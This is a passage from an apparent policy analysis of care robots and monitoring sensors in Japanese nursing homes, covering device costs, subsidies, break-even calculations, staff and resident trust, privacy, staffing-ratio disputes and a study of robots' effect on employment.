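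| Toileting aids | ¥418,000 | ¥330,000 | 34.0% | ¥1.12 million |
| Transfer aids | ¥570,000 | ¥474,000 | 30.9% | ¥1.66 million |
| Bathing aids | ¥3.32 million | ¥2.67 million | 37.0% | ¥6.49 million |

About a third of owners gave no price, so these figures are rough. The means are higher than the medians because a few facilities paid far more than the rest. The figure for transfer aids combines hoists, unpowered suits and powered machines, so it is not the price of a robot.

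A transfer aid costs more than twice as much as a monitoring device, but facilities that buy transfer aids get about three, while those that buy monitoring devices get about 30. Facilities with monitoring devices have therefore spent, on average, four times as much on them as facilities with transfer aids have spent on theirs.

Running costs are harder to estimate, because 60–69% of owners gave no figure. The median per unit was ¥5,000 for monitoring devices, ¥30,000 for transfer aids and ¥90,000 for bathing aids. The means were six to eight times higher, probably because running costs include lease payments, which some facilities make instead of buying the device. The results don't state what period these costs cover, but a year seems most likely.

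The ministry did not put a price on training, storage or networks, although many facilities had to deal with them. Among the 126 users of transfer and mobility aids, 84.1% had trained staff to use the device, and 38.1% complained about storage, preparation and upkeep. Among users of monitoring devices, 51.6% had changed the Wi-Fi or other parts of the building. The ministry's summary of the survey also reports a geriatric health facility's comment that repairing a staff intercom that has fallen into water can cost as much as buying a new one.

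### Who gains from a device

Among the same 126 users of transfer and mobility aids, 93.7% agreed at least somewhat that the device had eased the physical strain on staff, and 91.3% that it had made moving safer for residents. Only 12.7% agreed that it had improved the facility's finances. For bathing aids, 85.7% agreed that the device had eased strain and 8.3% that it had improved finances. For monitoring devices, 7.3% agreed that finances had improved.

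Economists call this a split incentive, meaning that one party pays for an investment and others get most of the benefit. A worker whose back stops hurting gains a great deal, while the home gains only indirectly, for example if she takes less sick leave or stays in the job longer. This indirect gain could still be large. Of the 126 users, 45.2% thought the device had helped them keep staff, compared with 19.0% of monitoring users.

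Long-term care insurance pays homes more for residents with heavier needs, so a device that keeps someone independent saves public money but may reduce the home's income. Among users of functional training devices, 35.4% thought the devices had kept residents' care levels stable or improved them, but only 15.5% saw a financial benefit.

Health ministry slides from June 2026 list fixed fees among the obstacles to AI robots in care, because these fees make buying a robot a heavy investment for providers. A subsidy is a reasonable remedy when most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer, but it has to be large enough to make up for the benefit the buyer does not receive.

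### Subsidy rates and ceilings

Recent subsidies have been generous. They covered three-quarters of the cost of providers' devices under the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget and four-fifths under the fiscal 2025 one. The regular prefectural scheme for fiscal 2026 covers at least three-quarters for providers that meet certain conditions and at least half for those that do not.

The regular scheme also has a ceiling of ¥1 million for each transfer or bathing aid and ¥300,000 for each of most other devices. At the mean prices in the survey, a three-quarters subsidy would work out as follows:

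| Device | Mean price | Subsidy | Home pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring device | ¥254,000 | ¥190,000 | ¥63,000 (25%) |
| Toileting aid | ¥418,000 | ¥300,000 (ceiling) | ¥118,000 (28%) |
| Transfer aid | ¥570,000 | ¥428,000 | ¥143,000 (25%) |
| Bathing aid | ¥3.32 million | ¥1 million (ceiling) | ¥2.32 million (70%) |

With a ceiling of ¥300,000, a home would pay ¥270,000 for an average transfer aid, almost twice what it pays under the higher ceiling. Bathing aids cost so much that the home pays most of the price even under the higher ceiling.

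To receive the subsidy, a provider has to submit a plan for improving its work, accept outside advice or training, and report the effects. For the three-quarters rate, it must also make its staffing more efficient and promise to pass any financial gain on to staff as higher wages. This benefits workers, but the provider can't count on keeping the savings that would justify its share of the price.

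Of the 2,155 providers in the survey that had installed care technology since April 2023, 69.0% had applied for a subsidy. Among the applicants, 53.0% received the full amount they asked for, 32.9% received part of it and 6.0% received nothing. Subsidies vary by prefecture, and they affect purchases enough that Eggleston and colleagues used the variation to estimate how robots affect staffing.

### The productivity add-on

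A subsidy pays once, when the home buys a device. The productivity add-on pays every month for as long as the home qualifies.

The lower tier is worth 10 units per resident per month and the upper tier 100. A unit is worth about ¥10, and slightly more in expensive regions, so a home with 90 residents would receive about ¥108,000 a year on the lower tier and ¥1.08 million on the upper.

To qualify for the lower tier, a home needs at least one of three technologies: monitoring devices, intercoms or similar tools for staff, and care-record software. It must also hold regular committee meetings and report once a year on residents' quality of life, working hours and paid leave. The upper tier requires all three technologies, with monitoring for every resident and intercoms for all care staff. The home must also divide tasks sensibly among its staff, for example by using assistants, show that the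 changes have produced results, and report on staff stress and how workers spend their time.

Insurance claims for August 2025 show how many facilities of each type received it:

| Type of facility | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Special nursing homes | 31.9% | 2.8% |
| Geriatric health facilities | 33.2% | 3.0% |
| Private nursing homes | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| Group homes for people with dementia | 17.2% | 0.8% |
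| All eligible services | 22.1% | 2.7% |

The upper tier pays ten times as much, but few homes think it is worth the trouble. Among facilities claiming the lower tier, 56.3% said it would be hard to buy intercoms for all staff, and 37.8% said the payment was too small for the work. One geriatric health facility told the ministry that it saw no need for a sensor on every bed and that the reports were too detailed.

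Equipping 90 beds at the median price would cost ¥13.5 million. Running costs of ¥5,000 per sensor per year would take ¥450,000 of the yearly ¥1.08 million, leaving ¥630,000. Even if the intercoms and software were free, the home would need about 21 years to recover its money without a subsidy, and more than five years if a subsidy covered three-quarters of the price. The upper tier is therefore useful extra income for a home that already wants full monitoring, but it gives other homes little reason to buy the equipment.

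### How many minutes a machine has to save

A device pays for itself when the staff time it saves is worth more than its yearly cost. Let $P$ be the purchase price, including any network, $s$ the share that a subsidy covers, $T$ the cost of training, $L$ the years the device lasts, $R$ the yearly running cost and $w$ the cost of an hour of staff time. The home breaks even if the device saves $m$ minutes a day, where

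$$m = \frac{\dfrac{P(1-s)+T}{L} + R}{365 \times w/60}$$

The table uses the mean prices and median running costs from the survey. The other inputs are assumptions: devices last five years, an hour of staff time costs ¥2,000 including bonuses and insurance, 20 workers each train for an hour, and the sensors need a ¥1 million network, which the subsidy covers at the same rate. If an hour of staff time cost ¥1,500 instead, staff would have to save a third more minutes to recover the purchase and running costs.

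| | One transfer aid | 30 bed sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, including network | ¥570,000 | ¥8.62 million |
| Training | ¥40,000 | ¥40,000 |
| Running cost per year | ¥30,000 | ¥150,000 |
| Yearly cost without subsidy | ¥152,000 | ¥1.88 million |
| Minutes to save per day | 12.5 | 155 |
| Yearly cost with three-quarters subsidy | ¥66,500 | ¥589,000 |
| Minutes to save per day | 5.5 | 48 |

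To pay for itself, each bed sensor has to save about five minutes of work a day without a subsidy, or 1.6 with one. In the ministry's trials, monitoring saved each night worker 17 minutes. A home with four workers on duty would therefore save 68 minutes a night, enough to cover the cost of 30 sensors with the subsidy but far too little without it. The same is true at the median price, where 30 sensors would have to save 103 minutes a day without the subsidy and 36 with it. The return would be lower if the home needed more than 30 sensors to save the full 17 minutes per worker.

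The answer for a transfer aid depends almost entirely on how staff use it. The ministry's slides report that when one worker with a transfer aid can take a resident to the toilet instead of two, each visit needs nine fewer minutes of transfer work. Two such visits a day would cover the cost of the machine without any subsidy. But a machine can also add time, as in the morning-shift example with Hug. This table shows the yearly result for one transfer aid:

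| Minutes saved per day | Example | Without subsidy | With three-quarters subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −11 | Hug in its fifth week, if a manual lift takes 3 minutes | −¥286,000 | −¥200,000 |
| 0 | No change in working time | −¥152,000 | −¥67,000 |
| 9 | One toilet visit a day with one worker instead of two | −¥43,000 | +¥43,000 |
| 18 | Two such visits | +¥67,000 | +¥153,000 |
| 43 | Skilled staff with Hug in the corridor, if a manual lift takes 3 minutes | +¥371,000 | +¥457,000 |

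The subsidy is worth ¥85,500 a year, the cost of seven minutes of staff time a day. That can be enough to justify buying a machine that saves a little time, but it is much too small to justify one that wastes time. A home that lost 11 minutes a day using a transfer aid would be about ¥134,000 a year worse off in staff time, even if it got the machine free.

These calculations are too favourable to both devices because they treat saved minutes as saved wages. A home spends less on wages only if it cuts overtime or employs fewer people, and 12 minutes spread over several workers will rarely let it cancel a shift. Only 3.3% of the facilities that use monitoring devices had reduced their night staff. In the others, workers may have had more time for residents or a calmer shift, which is valuable but brings in no extra money under fixed fees.

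They also leave out the prevention of back injuries, which is the benefit most buyers of transfer aids want. Suppose replacing a worker who leaves with a bad back costs ¥500,000. An unsubsidised transfer aid that saved no time would still pay for itself if it prevented one such departure every three years.

### Was cost the main barrier?

Facilities without care technology most often gave cost as the reason. This explanation is credible because many are small, subsidies cover only part of the bill, and some are in prefectures that offer little help.

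However, few facilities lacked care technology because they had been refused a subsidy. Of the 1,292 facilities with no such technology, only 85 had ever applied, and 32 of those had been unsuccessful. Among those that had never applied, 22.5% did not know enough about the subsidies and might buy something if someone explained the terms.

The 49.4% who said there was no device they wanted are weaker evidence against cost as the explanation than they look, because they may have meant that no device was worth its price, even with a subsidy. Comparing the devices with each other is a better test, because the same fixed fees apply to every kind.

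Price alone does not explain which aids residential facilities own. More of them own a bathing aid than a transfer aid, even though bathing aids cost almost six times as much per unit and the subsidy covers a much smaller share of the price. Homes pay for them because they have to bathe residents who cannot stand, and doing so by hand is hard. The comparison isn't perfect, because many homes bought their baths long ago, perhaps as part of the building.

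Purchases of monitoring devices support the same conclusion. Homes that could afford ¥6.9 million for sensors could presumably have afforded ¥143,000 for a subsidised transfer aid. Some bought both, but many more bought only the sensors. A shortage of money can explain why a home buys nothing, but not easily why it chooses the more expensive of two purchases.

A low price did little by itself to spread the online system for exchanging care plans. Membership barely rose when the government made the system free, although the ministry's slides cite an estimate that it cuts the time an office spends exchanging plans from 52.4 to 18.1 hours a month and halves the cost, from ¥134,000 to ¥67,000. Part of the reason is that the system, unlike a lift, is of little use to an office until its partners have joined too.

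Cost was therefore a barrier to buying any technology, and a serious one for homes that wanted a sensor on every bed. But it does little to explain why transfer aids fell behind sensors. The price of transfer aids mattered mainly because their benefit was so uncertain.

### Were sensors useful, or just well rewarded?

The timing does not support the idea that sensors spread largely because of the productivity add-on, which the government paid to homes that had them. In fiscal 2022, before the add-on existed, 30.0% of residential facilities already had monitoring devices. From then until autumn 2025, the speed of diffusion was about 0.25 a year, no faster than the 0.26 between 2015 and 2020. The comparison is rough because it combines two surveys and the add-on existed for only half of the later period.

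The add-on's lower tier, which most claimants are on, also doesn't require monitoring devices. In the survey, 91.1% of lower-tier claimants had care-record software and 64.0% had monitoring devices, so about a third qualified without the devices. On the same tier, 450 facilities had a monitoring device for every resident but were not claiming the upper tier. Evidently, they either had not bought full coverage to get the larger payment or had not yet met its other conditions.

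Most upper-tier claimants seem to have been well equipped from the start. Of the 717 in the survey, 70.4% claimed the upper tier without claiming the lower one first. One geriatric health facility told the ministry that it had all the necessary technology before 2024 and had to add only the committee and the reports. In cases like this, the government rewarded the home for technology it had already adopted.

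Few homes have used an older incentive, which since 2018 has let those with enough monitoring devices qualify for the night-staffing add-on with slightly fewer extra staff. In the random sample, only 8.2% of the special nursing homes and short-stay facilities did so, while 44.2% claimed the add-on under the ordinary rules. Of the 299 facilities in the whole survey that used the easier rule, 44.5% said they had changed nothing about their night work, so some may have wanted the payment more than the sensors.

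Purchase subsidies probably mattered more. Of the facilities using monitoring devices, 40.4% said financial support had prompted the purchase, as did 43.7% of those using transfer and mobility aids. Because these shares are similar, subsidies can't explain much of the difference between the two types of device.

Owners' judgements suggest that monitoring devices were more useful than transfer aids. Among facilities that had acquired monitoring devices, 78.2% had hoped to make the work more efficient and 66.8% said they had seen that benefit. For transfer aids, the shares were 53.5% and 38.8%. Only 1.2% of monitoring owners had seen no benefit at all, compared with 6.9% for transfer aids. Managers may be reluctant to admit that a device they chose was a mistake, but this should affect the answers for both kinds of device.

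Public money almost certainly helped sensors spread faster and let homes buy more of them. It was also available for transfer aids, with a higher limit, but it did not have the same effect.

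## Trust among residents, families and staff

A home that can afford a machine may still leave it unused because people don't trust it. Trust can mean being willing to accept a robot, believing that it is safe, or relying on it enough to stop doing the task yourself. A night worker may welcome bed sensors and believe they are accurate, yet still check every bedroom at two in the morning. Opinion polls mostly measure willingness, but a home saves labour only if its staff rely on the machine.

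### Who would accept care from a robot

The claim that over 80% of Japanese people would accept robot care comes from an online poll by Orix Living, a company that provides care for older people. The poll covered 1,238 people aged 40 or over, according to ST Office Tokyo's *Over 80% of Japanese positive about robotic nursing care*. Most of the support depended on a recommendation. Nippon.com's *Over 80% of Japanese Would Welcome Robot Caregivers* reports that 71.2% would accept robot care if someone recommended it, 13.1% said they would like to receive it, and 14.7% were opposed.

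The poll also asked which devices people would want if they needed care. About two-thirds chose equipment that helps with movement, while 23.1% of men and 33.1% of women chose a health monitor. Yet far more nursing homes own monitoring devices than own transfer aids.

Approval was high from the start of the government's programme. オリックス・リビング's *介護ロボットによる身体介護を約8割が肯定的* (2013), a press release on an earlier round of the poll, reported that about 80% of respondents were positive about physical care by robots. Its *介護離職せず家族の介護と仕事を両立できると思うのは約1割* (2015) again put the share at about 80%, although only about 30% wanted to use a communication robot in daily life. Such steady approval can't explain why some devices spread and others did not.

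Chiba University describes a larger survey on robots in private homes, led by the nursing researcher Sayuri Suwa and published in January 2026. The university reports 4,890 participants, but the results are based on answers from 1,122 actual or potential users and 83 developers. One question was, "Would you like to use a home-care robot when receiving care yourself?" People under 65 were the most willing, although they are the least likely to need care soon. People who followed news about robots were also more willing, but they may be more likely to answer a survey about robots.

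Approval can also be much higher than intended use. For *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), Londoño, Baumann and colleagues showed videos of four types of robot to 298 people who work in healthcare or have links to it. Of these, 152 lived in the United States, 146 in Mexico or Chile, and none in Japan. They rated each robot and their intention to use it within the next one or two years, both on a seven-point scale.

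| Robot's task | US: overall rating | US: intention to use | Mexico and Chile: overall rating | Mexico and Chile: intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver supplies | 5.8 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Help patients into bed | 5.5 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| Monitor vital signs | 5.7 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Help patients to move about | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 |

Overall ratings differ by about half a point between robots, but intention to use them is one to three points below approval. Participants in Mexico and Chile liked every robot more than the Americans did, yet had less intention of using any of them. One likely reason is that fewer hospitals there have such machines. Both groups rated Robear, the example of a robot that helps patients into bed, well above the midpoint, although it never got beyond research.

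### Why willingness predicts use poorly

People polled about care robots usually have to imagine using one. *Exploring Perceptions toward Home-Care Robots for Older People* (Suwa, Tsujimura and colleagues, 2020) reports 1,004 replies from older people, family carers and care professionals in Japan, Ireland and Finland. In Japan, 72% said they would like to use a home-care robot when receiving care, but only 9.3% had ever used a robot developed for care.

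The questionnaire's definition of a home-care robot covered monitoring, conversation, help with daily activities and managing medicines, so one person who answered yes might have pictured a sensor and another a machine that lifts people. The four-point answer scale also had no neutral option, so undecided people had to choose a positive or negative answer.

The people in these polls also rarely decide what a nursing home buys. In its autumn 2025 survey, the health ministry (厚生労働省) asked facilities what had prompted them to acquire their devices. Managers had proposed the purchase at 68.3% of the 126 facilities using transfer and mobility aids, and at 51.1% of those using monitoring devices. Care staff had proposed it at 49.2% and 33.9%, respectively. The ministry did not list residents or families as a possible answer.

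Care staff were therefore more likely to have asked for the physical aids than for the sensors, at least in facilities that still use them. This is evidence against the idea that staff were unwilling from the start. Staff often object only after they start working with a machine, as Wright saw at Sakura, so an earlier poll can't measure how they will feel about fetching it, waiting for it or working around it.

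### Safety and liability

Suwa and colleagues found that safety was the most common concern among their Japanese respondents, 97.9% of whom called it important. But 74.0% of facilities that had acquired transfer aids said the aids had made moving residents safer, and 73.9% of those with monitoring devices said the devices had helped to prevent accidents and near misses. These answers come only from facilities that were willing to buy, so fear of accidents may still have put others off.

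Under the health ministry's March 2024 rules, a home that wants the productivity add-on must record accidents and near misses caused by its devices, analyse them and work out how to prevent a repeat. It must also use past near misses in staff training. Staff must check the devices for faults at a set time each day, and the maker must help with regular inspections.

These rules make the home responsible for noticing problems, but they don't settle how the home and the maker would share liability if a resident were hurt. A manager can't assume that a faulty sensor would excuse the home. A sensor could increase the home's legal risk if it stored the time of an alert that nobody answered. But the same record could show that staff had responded quickly.

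### Privacy under monitoring

A home that claims the add-on must explain a monitoring device to the resident or family and get consent before putting it in a bedroom. The home may switch the device off if they wish. But the add-on's upper tier requires a device in every room, which gives the home a financial reason to seek consent.

For a resident with advanced dementia, the family's trust may matter more than the resident's. In the three-country survey, 93.7% of respondents in Japan, 83.1% in Finland and 76.4% in Ireland said that relatives who knew the user well should decide about a robot if the user could not. Families may reasonably care most about preventing falls, but the resident has to live with being watched by a camera.

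People who consent to monitoring also don't necessarily consent to every use of the data. Chiba University reports that about 80% of users in Suwa's later survey would share data such as vital signs and voice recordings with health professionals for research, but only 40–50% would share them with robot companies. In the earlier survey, 55.2% of Japanese respondents would let a robot take identifiable photographs or video with the user's permission. In Chiba University's account of a related study, Suwa complained that monitoring cameras were already being sold although users and developers had not discussed privacy or the proper use of personal information.

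Monitoring can also protect privacy. A sensor under the mattress may bother a resident less than a worker who opens the door several times a night. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 248 publications and found arguments that robots collect and transmit sensitive data, but also that human carers intrude on private life and that a robot has no personal interest in what it records. Similarly, 51.3% of Orix Living's respondents liked not having to worry about a robot's welfare.

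More accurate monitoring can require more intrusion, though. One geriatric health facility told the ministry that its bed sensors went off so often for some residents that staff had to keep going to their rooms. It bought some cameras so that staff could check what had happened before walking to the room. The cameras save trips and may help staff trust the alerts, but residents lose some privacy.

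### Do staff rely on the sensors?

Night rounds are the best available measure of reliance on monitoring devices. The ministry asked 2,705 facilities that use these devices about residents who need someone to visit them at night. For these residents, 77.6% of the facilities still made regular rounds, while 20.0% made no regular rounds and sent staff to individual rooms when, for example, a sensor reacted.

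The ministry also asked how night work had changed, and facilities could give several answers:

| Change since introducing monitoring | Share of facilities |
|---|---|
| Replaced regular rounds with visits based on residents' condition | 40.4% |
| Made rounds less frequent | 35.8% |
| Limited rounds to certain residents or areas | 20.8% |
| Changed the route between rooms | 9.8% |
| Moved some night tasks to the daytime | 4.7% |
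| Cut night staff | 3.3% |
| Did not review the rounds | 25.0% |

At least 18% of facilities must have said both that they still made regular rounds and that they had replaced them with visits based on need, probably because they use different routines for different residents. About 70% reported some change, so most rely on their sensors to some extent.

Legal requirements explain only some of the rounds that staff still make. Health ministry rules let homes that use sensors run with fewer night staff, but these homes can't abolish regular rounds for everyone. They must decide resident by resident whether to keep the rounds, and test the new arrangement for at least three months at normal staffing levels. Few homes use this option. Homes that claim only the add-on must consider regular rounds for residents at particular risk, but they don't have to make any.

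The small number of homes that cut night staff is weak evidence of distrust, because the law allows only a small cut. In geriatric health facilities with sensors for every resident, for example, the minimum night staff falls from two workers to 1.6, according to the ministry's slides.

Staff probably make many of the rounds to provide good care. The question was about residents who need a visit, and some of them need a clean diaper, a change of position or reassurance. Staff would have to provide these even if the sensor never made a mistake.

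Rounds also limit the harm when a sensor fails. Suppose a sensor detects nine falls in ten and a worker arrives three minutes after each alert. Staff discover the other falls on their next round, or at the end of an eight-hour night if they make no rounds. If falls are equally likely at any time, the delays are:

| Night routine | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds every two hours, no sensor | 60 minutes | 2 hours |
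| Sensor and rounds every two hours | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 60 = 9 minutes | 2 hours |
| Sensor and rounds every four hours | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 120 = 15 minutes | 4 hours |
| Sensor, no rounds | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 240 = 27 minutes | 8 hours |

With these assumptions, a sensor alone finds falls sooner on average than rounds alone. But if the sensor misses a fall, the resident could lie on the floor all night, so staff can believe that a sensor is accurate and still keep some rounds. Halving the number of rounds adds only six minutes to the average delay, so reducing them, as over a third of facilities have done, looks like a sensible compromise.

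The quarter of facilities that did not review their rounds are the most likely to distrust their sensors. But distrust may not be the reason, because many facilities have sensors for only some of their residents. A home with sensors on ten of its 90 beds has little reason to reorganise its night rounds. The ministry could test for distrust by comparing only homes with sensors on every bed and recording what staff do on each visit.

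### Is Japanese culture unusually welcoming to robots?

A popular idea is that Japanese people take easily to robots, partly because they grow up with friendly ones in comics and animation. Suwa and colleagues found some support for this. About 61% of their Japanese respondents had come across robots through the news, animation, comics and other media, and the researchers think this familiarity explains why willingness was relatively high. In Finland, by contrast, 46% had a negative impression of robots. The differences in willingness are less clear:

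| | Japan | Ireland | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 528 | 296 | 180 |
| Would use a robot when caring for family | 70% | 67% | 53% |
| Would use a robot when receiving care | 72% | 69% | 53% |
| Have used a robot developed for care | 9.3% | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Care professionals among respondents | 60% | 46% | 37% |

The three-point gap between Japan and Ireland could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. The gap with Finland is too large for that, but differences between the samples could account for part of it. Two-thirds of the Japanese respondents were under 65, compared with 39% of the Finns, and Suwa's later survey found that people under 65 were more willing. The Japanese sample also came from a single prefecture, where the team distributed about 5,300 questionnaires and received 528 usable replies.

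Reported acceptance of care robots can depend more on the survey than on the country. Suwa and colleagues cite a 2017 European Union poll in which only 26% of Irish and 25% of Finnish respondents were comfortable with the idea of a robot providing services and companionship when they were old or infirm. In their own survey, 69% of Irish and 53% of Finnish respondents said they would use a home-care robot when receiving care. The two Irish figures differ by 43 percentage points.

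How pollsters group answers can also create an apparent cultural contrast. Suwa and colleagues report that over 80% of people in a German poll had negative or ambivalent feelings about care robots. Orix Living counted people who would accept a robot if one were recommended as positive. If it had counted them as ambivalent, 85.9% of its Japanese respondents would have been ambivalent or opposed, similar to the German result.

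Nursing homes' use of robots is stronger evidence against the cultural explanation. Robots that talk and keep people company remain rare there, and owners abandon them far more often than they abandon monitoring devices. If a fondness for robots had driven adoption, these robots should have done especially well. Suwa and colleagues single out Denmark as an exception to the slow spread of assistive technology, although it lacks Japan's reputation for loving robots.

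## Staffing rules, unions and migrant workers

Labour politics here means conflict over who does care work, how many workers the law requires, and who benefits from the time a machine saves. If a bed sensor saves a night worker 17 minutes, the worker could rest, the residents could get more attention, or the operator could eventually employ fewer people. Operators and unions have argued about this for years, mainly over the rule that a home must have one care worker or nurse for every three residents.

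### How a staffing ratio limits savings

A legal minimum caps the number of jobs a machine can replace. Suppose a home has $N$ residents and $W$ full-time workers, and machines save a share $s$ of the work. The number of workers the home can do without is the smaller of $sW$ and $W - N/3$. With 90 residents, the minimum is 30 workers:

| Workers now | Above the minimum | Can leave if machines save 5% of the work | Can leave if machines save 25% |
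|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 33 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 41 | 11 | 2 | 10 |
| 45 | 15 | 2 | 11 |

The cap is severe for homes near the minimum staffing level, but most homes are well above it. In July 2026 the health ministry (厚生労働省) put the average in special nursing homes with shared rooms at 2.2 residents per worker (third row of the table). Even the government's staffing goal for 2040, about 2.7 residents per worker, is within the limit of three. The ratio is therefore not what prevents the average home from operating with fewer staff.

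The staffing minimum still gives managers a reason to keep spare workers, because a home that falls below it loses 30% of its fees. For a home with 90 residents in shared rooms, all at the highest care level, the loss would be about ¥7 million a month, roughly what 20 full-time workers cost at ¥2,000 an hour. In a health ministry paper of March 2026, operators complained that the cut takes effect so soon after someone leaves that they have to find a replacement at any price, and they asked for a grace period of three or four months.

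A private home must also have at least one worker on duty at night, and a special nursing home with small residential units must have at least one in each unit. Even very good sensors don't allow a home to go below these minimums.

### Operators against unions

The fiscal 2021 fee revision loosened some staffing rules, including those for night shifts, for homes that used technology. The Japan Federation of Medical Workers' Unions (日本医療労働組合連合会, 2021) objected in *2021年度介護報酬改定に向けた「社会保障審議会・介護給付費分科会」議論に対する声明*. It said that homes already employed more people than the law required, yet workers still could not take their breaks and days off or give residents enough care. It considered current staffing the minimum homes needed. Care workers earned over ¥80,000 a month less than workers in other industries, and the federation accused the government of using machines to cover up its failure to recruit.

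In December 2021 SOMPO Care, one of Japan's largest care companies, asked the government to go further. The company's submission to the Regulatory Reform Council, which advises the government on loosening rules, opened with a forecast that the number of people certified as needing care would rise from 6.04 million in 2025 to 7.49 million in 2040, while the working-age population shrank.

The company said it could run private homes with fewer workers than the ratio required, according to the council's summary. It would use sensors wherever possible and analyse how each resident's actual care differed from the plan to predict who would need help. It proposed a trial under government supervision, followed by an early change in the rules if no problems emerged. It also wanted to raise its care workers' pay as part of the change.

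The ministry agreed to run trials from about April 2022, and in June the cabinet told it to decide by the end of fiscal 2023. When the ministry's fee committee discussed lower staffing in September 2023, one concern was that it would leave particular staff members with extra work, according to a newsletter from the software company Wiseman.

Both sides had a point. The union federation was right that staffing above the minimum does not prove that a home has workers to spare. But because a typical home already staffs above the minimum, lowering it would not, on its own, make the home cut anyone. A lower minimum matters more when a home's finances get worse, because the home can then make cuts that the old rule would have prevented.

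### The 2024 exception and the homes that use it

Since April 2024 a private home with care services has been able to employ as few as 0.9 workers for every three residents, instead of one. A home with 90 residents can therefore have 27 workers rather than 30. In return, the ministry requires it to use several technologies, divide tasks sensibly among staff, and show that it has maintained the quality of care and lightened the work.

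On paper, the exception is worth a lot of money. Three full-time workers at ¥2,000 an hour cost about ¥12.5 million a year, while unsubsidized sensors for 90 beds would cost about ¥5 million a year at the earlier prices, assuming they last five years. Yet local governments had reported only 27 homes using the exception by mid-January 2026, according to the health ministry's autumn 2025 survey. That is roughly 0.4% of the about 6,500 private homes that were eligible by type.

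The ministry asked 479 private homes why they had not applied. Of these, 39.0% said it would be hard to use several technologies, 38.2% did not want to run at the lower staffing level, and 27.3% thought it would be hard to prove the benefits. Only 6.5% were considering an application.

The few homes that use the exception run with very few staff. Seven of them reported an average of 0.90 workers, apparently per three residents, compared with 1.29 at facilities that claim the productivity add-on. Eight reported average overtime of 1.3 hours a month, compared with 4.7 at the add-on facilities. This is some evidence that lower staffing need not mean longer hours. But these homes are probably unusually well organised, and overtime does not measure how hard people work during a shift.

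One home told the ministry that it had added eight-hour night shifts alongside its old 16-hour ones, and that staff could now take naps. But with few staff, it found rosters harder to draw up and worried about being short-staffed at night. Another home moved older workers to daytime support tasks and met resistance from staff.

Facilities receiving the add-on could cut staffing by about 22% and still meet the ordinary minimum. The old rule already allowed those cuts and they did not make them, which helps explain why so few homes want a looser rule. The government is still trying to promote the exception, and the Regulatory Reform Council took it up again in December 2025.

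A newer dispute is over a 2026 bill that would allow looser staffing rules in areas that are losing population. In June the trade union confederation Rengo told a parliamentary committee that the government should not relax the rules lightly, because of the risks to quality and safety. The argument for relaxing them is that some areas will have too few people to staff a home, whatever technology it has.

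The 2026 fee revision pays for a rise of ¥10,000 a month for care staff in general and another ¥7,000 for care workers whose employers try to improve productivity or cooperate with other providers. Workers therefore benefit when their employer takes part, but the money comes from the insurance scheme and does not depend on how much time the machines save.

None of this explains why transfer aids fell behind sensors. The unions objected to rules that let homes replace staff with sensors, but sensors spread anyway. No comparable rule let homes employ fewer staff if they used lifting machines. Labour politics has probably limited operators' gains from technology more than their choice of devices.

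### Did robots replace workers?

Eggleston and colleagues used a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes to estimate how robots affect staffing. About 26% of the homes had a robot of some kind. These homes employed an average of 47.7 care workers, compared with 40.4 at the others, but they were also larger and had more residents with severe needs. After the researchers adjusted for many such differences, homes with robots had only about 4% more care workers, a difference that could be due to chance.

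Adjustment can't remove differences that nobody measured. For example, a home may buy robots because it struggles to recruit, which would make robots look worse for employment than they are. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a home buys a robot but has no other effect on its staffing. Their instrument was the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise in 2017, divided by its number of nursing homes. It ranged from zero to 1.16 robots per home and averaged 0.21.

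The method has two steps. The first measures how much more often homes had robots where the plans were larger. An extra planned robot per home raised the probability of having one by about 43 percentage points. The second step uses only this part of the variation in adoption to explain staffing. In its simplest form, the calculation is

$$\text{effect of having a robot} = \frac{\text{effect of the subsidy plan on staffing}}{\text{effect of the subsidy plan on adoption}}$$

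The published estimates imply that an extra planned robot per home was associated with about 12% more care workers. Dividing 0.119 by 0.428 gives an effect of 0.278, or about 28%.

| Outcome | After ordinary adjustment | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | +4%* | +28% |
| Nurses | +7% | +39% |
| All employees | +6%* | +26% |
| Regular care workers | +3%* | −8%* |
| Non-regular care workers | +8%* | About double |
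| Managers who call retention a problem | −2 points* | −26 points |

*Could be due to chance.

All of the growth was among non-regular workers, who are on part-time or other flexible contracts. The estimated fall in retention problems is very large, given that only about a third of managers reported them. But the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 50 percentage points.

### How far to trust the 28%

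Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan’s elder care worker shortage* (2026) describes the subsidies as a natural experiment that let the researchers "confidently isolate" the effect of robots. That claim is too strong. The subsidies predict adoption well, and prefectures with and without them had similar labour markets. But by 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures offered a subsidy, so many of those without one in 2017 may just have been slower to introduce it. Using the plans for 2016 instead gave similar results.

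The harder condition to meet is that the plans affected staffing only through robots. Prefectures paid for the robots from a fund for improving care, which they could also spend on other things. The researchers adjusted for whether a prefecture subsidised recruitment, but not for how much it spent. The method magnifies small errors. If half of the 12% difference in staffing came from other policies, the estimated effect of robots would fall from 28% to 14%.

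The size of the result is another reason for doubt. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase would be about 12 people. In 2017 a typical subsidy covered half the price of a robot, up to ¥100,000, and the most common robot was a monitoring device. It is hard to believe that a few bed sensors led a home to hire 12 more care workers. The study also found no clear effect on revenue, which leaves no obvious way to pay 26% more employees.

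The most likely explanation is that the survey counted people rather than hours. Suppose a home has 30 regular and 12 non-regular care workers, and replaces five of the regular ones with ten people who each work half the hours. It now has 47 care workers instead of 42, or 12% more, but they work the same total hours. Eggleston and colleagues accept that robots may not have changed full-time-equivalent staffing. The study is therefore better evidence that robots were associated with more part-time work than that they increased the total amount of care.

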